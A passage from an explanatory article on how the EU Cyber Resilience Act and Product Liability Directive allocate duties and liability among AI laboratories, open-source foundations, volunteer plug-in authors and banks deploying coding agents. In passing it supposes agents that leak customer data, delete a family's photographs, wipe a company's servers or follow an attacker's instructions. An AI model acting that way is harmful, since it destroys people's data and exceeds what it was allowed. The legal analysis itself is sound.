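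The Act also gives stewards duties but no funding. A policy brief from the German Informatics Society, GI (2026), reports that about 73% of German companies use open-source components, but only about half of them help to develop the software. Dorel (2026) outlines EU plans that include support for European stewards and a fund-like "Open Source Maintenance Instrument". If that instrument pays maintainers regularly, it could help a project like OpenSSL more than a written security policy would.

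### The Product Liability Directive

The Directive replaces product liability rules from 1985. It keeps strict liability, under which an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The central change, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), is that software now counts as a product however the customer gets it, including as a cloud service. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

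Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a manufacturer builds it into a commercial product and a defect in it harms someone, the manufacturer may have to pay, but the volunteer who wrote it does not. According to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, as it can under the Act.

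Several of the Directive's rules would help in a dispute like the one over the shop's support agent, where every supplier could blame another:

- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.
- The manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a hacker exploited the flaw.
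- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it refuses.

But the shop's customers couldn't use these rules for the leak itself. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Copying someone's address causes none of these, so a customer would have to rely on data protection law instead. The Directive could apply if an agent deleted a family's photographs.

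Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose agent wipes its servers still depends on its contract for compensation. The rule therefore excludes the largest losses in cases like the CrowdStrike outage, where most of the customers were businesses.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and their progress was uneven. Germany published its new act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, such as software suppliers, subject to protection for trade secrets. Such disclosure could help show whether a model, a harness or a plug-in failed.

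Spain was still at an early stage of putting the directive into national law in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but it had published no draft law when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) came out on 4 December. If a country is late, its old rules may continue to matter, because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The old rules also still apply everywhere to products that reached the market before 9 December.

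### A laboratory, a foundation, a volunteer and a bank

Suppose an AI laboratory publishes a free, open-source coding agent that works with its paid model. The agent connects to tools through a protocol hosted by a foundation. A volunteer writes a policy plug-in that blocks dangerous tool calls, and a bank deploys the agent with the plug-in.

| Actor | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
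|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Probably the manufacturer of the agent | Probably liable for its defects |
| Foundation | Probably the steward of the protocol's software | Exempt while its work is non-commercial |
| Volunteer | No duties | Exempt |
| Bank, with the agent for staff only | No duties as a manufacturer | Not liable as a manufacturer |
| Bank, with the agent in its customer app | Manufacturer of the app | Liable for defects in the app, including the plug-in |

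The laboratory charges nothing for the agent but earns money whenever the agent calls the model. The Act treats using free software to make money from another service as a sign of commercial activity, so the laboratory is probably a manufacturer. It could argue that it is only a steward, because the code is open and it sells the model separately. That argument is weak if the agent works only with the laboratory's model and stronger if users can easily choose another company's, but the Act sets no threshold.

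If the agent can't work without the laboratory's model, the software that runs the model on the laboratory's servers probably counts as part of the product. Replacing the model could then be a "substantial modification" under the Act, which would make the result a new product that needs a new assessment. That depends on whether the change alters the agent's purpose or raises its security risk in a way the laboratory hadn't foreseen. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so they will want a clearer answer.

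**The foundation** fits the definition of a steward if companies that use the protocol in their products also fund it or contribute regularly, as they do with MCP. Its duties cover software such as the official development kits. The Act probably doesn't apply to the protocol's specification, because that is a document, even if a weak rule in it leaves users exposed.

It is less clear who is responsible for MCP itself. Under the guidance, whoever publishes open-source software and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it. The Linux Foundation hosts the protocol, but both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. Unless a regulator decided that Anthropic supplied the development kits commercially, nobody would be legally required to give them the safer default that OX Security wanted. A company that built one of the kits into a commercial product would still have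 to make that product secure by default.

**The volunteer** can't be a steward, because a steward has to be an organisation. Charging for the plug-in would make them a manufacturer, but it is less clear whether selling support for it would. Under the Act's recitals, pricing support above cost may indicate a commercial activity, whereas under the guidance, merely offering paid support isn't enough. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could follow the recital instead.

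**The bank** has no manufacturer's duties if only its own staff use the agent. In that case the Act requires nobody to check the plug-in, although it may be the enforcement point the bank depends on most. The bank must still manage the risk under DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance.

If the bank puts the agent in a mobile app under its own name, it has to check the plug-in, fix any flaws it finds and send the fixes to the volunteer. It must also work out which of its internal systems count as part of the app. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, complained about this in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), because most of a bank's network supports its app in some way. The law firm Noerr says the July guidance has a part on banking apps.

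Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an insurer whose customer app runs on Amazon's cloud. The insurer has to report a severe incident in the app, but not one in Amazon's general infrastructure, which Amazon didn't build for the insurer. By the same logic, a general-purpose model that a bank rents is probably not part of the bank's product. The product would then exclude the component most likely to follow an attacker's instructions, although the bank would still have to design the rest of its app with that risk in mind.

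### Agents sold only as hosted services

The two laws differ most over agents that run entirely on the vendor's servers.

| How the customer uses the agent | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the whole agent | Applies | Applies |
| Installs an app that depends on the vendor's servers | Applies to the app and the server software it needs | Applies |
| Opens a website | Generally doesn't apply | Applies |

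Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* quotes the Commission's position that software that runs remotely and is "merely accessed by the user" isn't a product for that reason alone. Medium-sized and larger cloud companies have security duties under another law, the NIS2 Directive. Those duties cover the company's networks and systems but don't include the Act's rules on a product's defaults and support period.

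Whether the Act covers an app's servers depends on whether the processing happens at a distance, whether the app would lose a function without it, and whether the manufacturer designed the processing software or is responsible for it. A vendor that offers one agent through both an app and a website will probably meet all three conditions for the app. The Act would then cover the servers, and in practice website users would benefit from the same security. A vendor that offered only the website could avoid the Act altogether.

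It is unclear how much installed software a hosted agent needs before the Act applies to it. A browser extension that lets the agent click on pages is a product if the vendor supplies it commercially. The extension is useless without the agent on the server, which suggests that the Act covers the server software too. But the recitals limit the duty to processing that the product needs for its functions, and exclude the security of the manufacturer's network as a whole. Vendors and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether the duty covers a shared model or a central policy engine.

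An agent sold only through a website can therefore fall outside the Act's requirement for secure defaults, even though its customers depend most on the vendor's built-in controls. The Product Liability Directive gives the vendor some incentive to keep those controls working, because a vendor that can still update its product can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. This doesn't help business customers, who can't claim under the Directive.

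### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like either of these. Since 2023, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has published "secure by design" guidance, in which it asks software companies to take more responsibility for their customers' security and ship safe defaults. In 2024 it added a voluntary pledge with goals such as fewer default passwords and better reporting of flaws. The goals overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the pledge carries no fine for companies that ignore them. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

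In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for evidence on securing AI agents, and the following month it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Its standards will be voluntary, but customers could cite them when asking vendors for the hooks that Errico describes, and a large customer could make compliance a condition of buying an agent.
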